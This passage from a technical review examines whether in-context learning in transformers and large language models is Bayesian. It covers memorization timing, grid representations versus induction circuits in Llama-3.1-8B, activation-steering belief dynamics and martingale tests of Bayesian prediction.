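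Later terms depend on finer statistics of the training lists, such as their skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (weight of the tails). A finite sample from a Gaussian distribution has this extra structure even though the distribution itself does not. Learning this structure pulls the predictions towards the training lists, and the model starts to memorize.

Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers trained on 256 tasks. They compared ordinary Gaussian tasks with two symmetric sets, one with kurtosis reduced to 30% and the other with no kurtosis. All the models first approached ridge regression. The models trained on ordinary tasks were the first to memorize, followed by those trained on tasks with reduced kurtosis. The models trained on tasks with no kurtosis kept generalizing until training ended.

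This seriously challenges Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. The two symmetric sets contain the same number of tasks and should take about the same space to store, so their complexity penalties should be similar. Turnbull and Simon also found that the small differences between the sets' memorizing predictors did not explain the timing. However, they did not fit the formula to these runs.

In a more extreme case, they trained a fixed-feature network on four tasks, chosen to have a mean of zero and equal spread in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after a billion samples, although their theory predicts it eventually would. By Wurgaft and colleagues' measure, memorizing four tasks should require very little complexity.

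The underfitting theory does not require fitting curves to the training runs, but so far it covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs. It also does not explain why Gibson and colleagues found different circuits for generalizing and memorizing in their Markov-chain models. Both theories rely on a simplicity bias, but Turnbull and Simon define simplicity as low polynomial degree, while Wurgaft and colleagues define it as short program length.

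### Bayesian under what assumptions?

Whether Raventós and colleagues were right to call generalizing models "non-Bayesian" also depends on what one assumes. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that a learner with a prior that favours simpler predictors can rationally give G more weight, even when M has the lower training loss. They fitted the strength of that prior to each map, so their results show that the models behave like Bayesian learners with suitable constraints, but don't provide independent evidence for those constraints. In their view, the right question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and they answer that it is approximately so given a simplicity bias and diminishing returns from training data.

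## Whether the account holds for large language models

In the small-model experiments, the researchers chose the training tasks, so they could calculate M and G exactly. Nobody can list the tasks in a large language model's training text or write down the distribution they came from. Most studies of these models also start after training and vary the amount of context, so they look for a change of strategy within one context, not over the course of training.

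### Coin flips and Markov chains

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues published the first version of *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* in October 2023. They tested OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They gave the models sequences of coin flips of varying length. The models could produce flips that looked random, but when the context repeated a pattern, they switched sharply from such flips to exact repetition as the context grew.

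Bayes' rule can explain why such a change looks sudden. Each flip has a probability of one half if the coin is fair, but is certain if the sequence follows a repeating pattern, so each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. If the odds start at a million to one against it, they are about even after 20 flips and about a thousand to one in favour after ten more. The evidence grows at a constant rate, but nearly all the visible change happens within a few flips.

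Park and colleagues included a small test of three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, in their Markov-chain paper. The models' predictions fell between single-state and transition inference, and the larger models did better. The test could not detect retrieval, because there was no known set of training chains to compare the predictions with.

### Words on a grid

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Lubana co-authored, examined the internal representations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to a neighbouring word, and had the model predict the next word from the resulting list. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid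 neighbours.

The researchers also recorded the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. They averaged the recent activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot did not resemble the grid when the context was short, but with a long context, the words in the later layers formed a recognizable four-by-four grid. Rings and hexagonal grids gave similar results. When the researchers put the days of the week in a shuffled order around a ring, the usual weekly order still occupied the first two directions, but the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

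To measure the match, Park, Lee and colleagues added up the squared distances between neighbouring words' averages. This sum, called the Dirichlet energy, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to make predictions.

However, a random walk on a graph is also a Markov chain, so transition inference is enough to solve the task. Any word that has followed "apple" before must be a neighbour of "apple", so the model can copy it as a valid next word. The researchers considered this explanation and rejected it because the model's accuracy did not follow the curve they expected from copying. But they assumed that copying works perfectly once a word has appeared once or twice, which may not be true of real attention heads.

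They also tested the structure directly by shifting a word's activation to another word's position on the plot. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the second word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. Adjusting three directions instead of two raised this to 68%. They called the test preliminary and concluded that the structure had some causal role.

### Does the grid do any work?

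Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the grid is a by-product of copying. An induction head depends on previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding token to each token's activation. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation becomes a blend of the word and its neighbours. Arditi reproduced this effect without a language model by giving 16 words random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round produced a clear grid.

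Arditi then disabled attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy but left the grid intact, while disabling the strongest previous-token heads damaged both.

Jack Ransome (2026) repeated the experiment in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* and removed the three directions in the activations that contained most of the grid. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, while removing three random directions had no effect.

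| What the researcher removed | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 90% | Both |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | Arditi |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% | Arditi |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% | Arditi |
| Three grid directions | 70% | Ransome |
| Grid directions and 32 previous-token heads | 20% | Ransome |

Random guessing among the 16 words would score about 19%. Ransome concludes that previous-token heads account for most of the performance, and that the grid is part of how they contribute to it. But the directions that separate the words on the plot may also help the model identify the current word, so removing them could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the graph.

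Arditi's account also does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, when previous-token heads are active from the start of the sequence. Arditi acknowledges this, and also that the toy calculation leaves out most of what a real network does.

Even if the structure helps with the next word, models seem unable to use it for much else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested four open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The models predicted valid neighbours reliably when the walk was at the start of their reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer, although their activations matched the graph equally well.

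In a harder task, examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", followed the walk, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The best accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when given the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models in 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words lay along a line but failed almost completely on grids. Newer models may do better.

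In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that models both copy transitions and infer the graph. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring in one context and found both shapes in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, in separate directions. When they replaced the final token's activation in a late layer with one from a walk on the other graph, the model's predictions switched to that graph, even for moves that the original context had never shown.

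This is weaker evidence for inference than it seems, because the replacement activation came from a context that would have contained those moves and so could have carried copied transitions. The researchers' measure of graph structure also rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, as the ring became visible, whereas a better match should have lowered it.

So far, induction circuits explain most of the model's performance on this task. The result is still an example of transition inference in a pretrained model, but it is not good evidence that the model works out the whole graph.

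### Adding examples and steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* is the most direct attempt to extend the Bayesian account to language models. Bigelow, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues published it in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. To make the vector, the researchers ran a model on two sets of prompts, one showing the target behaviour and one not, and subtracted the second set's average activation from the first's. They multiplied the vector by a steering strength, m, and added it at one layer. A negative m pushes the model away from the behaviour.

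Their theory has two hypotheses: either the context calls for the target behaviour, or it does not. With k examples of the behaviour in the context, the log posterior odds in its favour are:

log odds = b + a × m + γ × k^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds and a is the effect of one unit of steering. γ sets the scale of the evidence and α makes each further example count for less, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for training. The number of examples in the context replaces the number of training steps in that formula. The probability of the target behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

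As in the training formula, the prior and the evidence from the examples are logarithms, so they add. Steering adds a third term if the model represents the behaviour linearly, meaning that the log odds rise in proportion to how far the activation extends in a particular direction. Moving the activation a fixed distance in that direction then changes the log odds by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt contains, so the researchers treat steering as a change in the prior.

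In an invented example with b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are −6 + 2m + √k.

| Steering strength (m) | Examples needed for even odds | Probability of the behaviour after 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 64 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 36 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.73 |

Near the switching point, a small change in either the examples or the steering can change the behaviour a lot. In general, the odds are even when k = [−(a × m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

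The main experiments used instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers chose five personality traits or attitudes that the models rarely express by default. Each prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that matched the trait, followed by a new question. For each model and trait, they fitted the four parameters to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths.

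They then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for switching points. The other two small models gave similar results, except that the correlation for Qwen's switching points was lower, at 0.91. The formula also worked for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.98) and for a task with deliberately swapped sentiment labels (0.96). It was less accurate for traits that the models already expressed readily (0.87).

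The predictions are accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the omitted steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the fit included data for every number of examples. The targets were also averages over 100 random sets of examples, and the researchers report that the formula fits averages better than individual results.

The formula broke down when steering was too strong. Beyond a strength of about 3 for some traits and 1.5 for others, the models' answers drifted towards chance, even with many examples in the context. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini, and worked at only one or a few layers in the models it did affect. The researchers suggest that some models may represent these behaviours non-linearly or not at all, or that their method of making the vectors may have been at fault.

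The results support the claim that the effects of examples and steering add in log odds. They do not show that steering changes a prior, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect in the formula. They also do not show that a language model contains anything like M and G, because the two hypotheses concern a behaviour and its absence.

An S-shaped curve can also fit well when the Bayesian explanation is wrong. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues compared a Bayesian formula with three other curves on small transformers trained on synthetic data (*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, 2024). All four fitted the effect of extra examples about equally well, with average errors between 2.7% and 2.8%. The Bayesian formula did better when the researchers fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, with an error of 4.9% compared with 6.2% for the best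 alternative.

Arora and colleagues also used their formula to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that made it an assistant. That training lowered the prior for unwanted behaviour but did not make the behaviour harder to learn from examples. This is consistent with the idea that the prior can change separately from the evidence.

### A condition that Bayesian prediction must meet

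In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the martingale property rather than fitting a curve. Any Bayesian predictor has this property when the order of the data does not matter. Suppose a model predicts the next observation, then generates some observations of its own and predicts again. Its average prediction over many such runs should equal its original prediction, because the generated data contain no new information.

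G has this property in the urn example. After two reds and a blue, it gives red a probability of 0.60. If it then generates another red, the probability rises to 4/6, and if it generates a blue, the probability falls to 3/6. It generates a red 60% of the time, so the average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6, which is still 0.60.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, all now old. Given 50 coin flips, most models met the condition when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with simple invented medical records. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

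They acknowledge that long runs are a severe test. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step, it will lose track in about 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. But this does not excuse the failures on shorter runs.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, because their predictions change when the same examples appear in a different order. They ask how much this reduces accuracy. They show that the average loss from using one order equals the loss from averaging the predictions over all orders, plus an extra amount that is never negative. If the total loss is small, the effect of order must also be small.

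They tested two Qwen 2.5 models, mixing 1% random guessing into the predictions to avoid probabilities of zero. After 256 binary symbols, the models' log loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 bits per symbol higher than a Bayesian predictor's (a fair coin flip carries one bit). With so many symbols, however, counting frequencies gives almost the same answer as Bayes' rule. In a harder task, predicting a digit from two variables, the gap was still 0.32 bits after 100 examples.

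Falck and colleagues' results therefore rule out exact Bayesian prediction in the models they tested, but the belief-dynamics formula could still hold as an approximation. It describes averages over many sets of examples, and averaging hides much of the effect of the examples' order. The formula is less reliable for predicting a model's answer to a single prompt.

### Behaviour as a guide to interpretability

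In a talk at Stanford in February 2026, Lubana argued that a Bayesian model of a network's behaviour should guide the study of its internals. Researchers would first find a Bayesian model that predicts the network's outputs, then work out how the network's activations would have to be arranged to support that behaviour, and choose their tools accordingly. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. According to the talk's abstract, existing tools of this kind are limited by their assumptions about geometry, and no single tool will suit every behaviour.

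The graph experiments suggest a limit to this approach, because copying transitions and inferring the graph can produce similar predictions. Arditi and Ransome had to disable parts of the network to investigate which one the model was doing.

Lubana also described a practical use in the talk, comparing steering and similar interventions to rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and discarding the bad ones. Training a model to produce the remaining answers directly would avoid repeating this process each time. A simple version of the method reduced hallucinated claims in an open-source language model by 58%, at a hundredth of the cost of using a leading model as a judge. The gain is substantial, but the method could work even if the model's own predictions are only roughly Bayesian.
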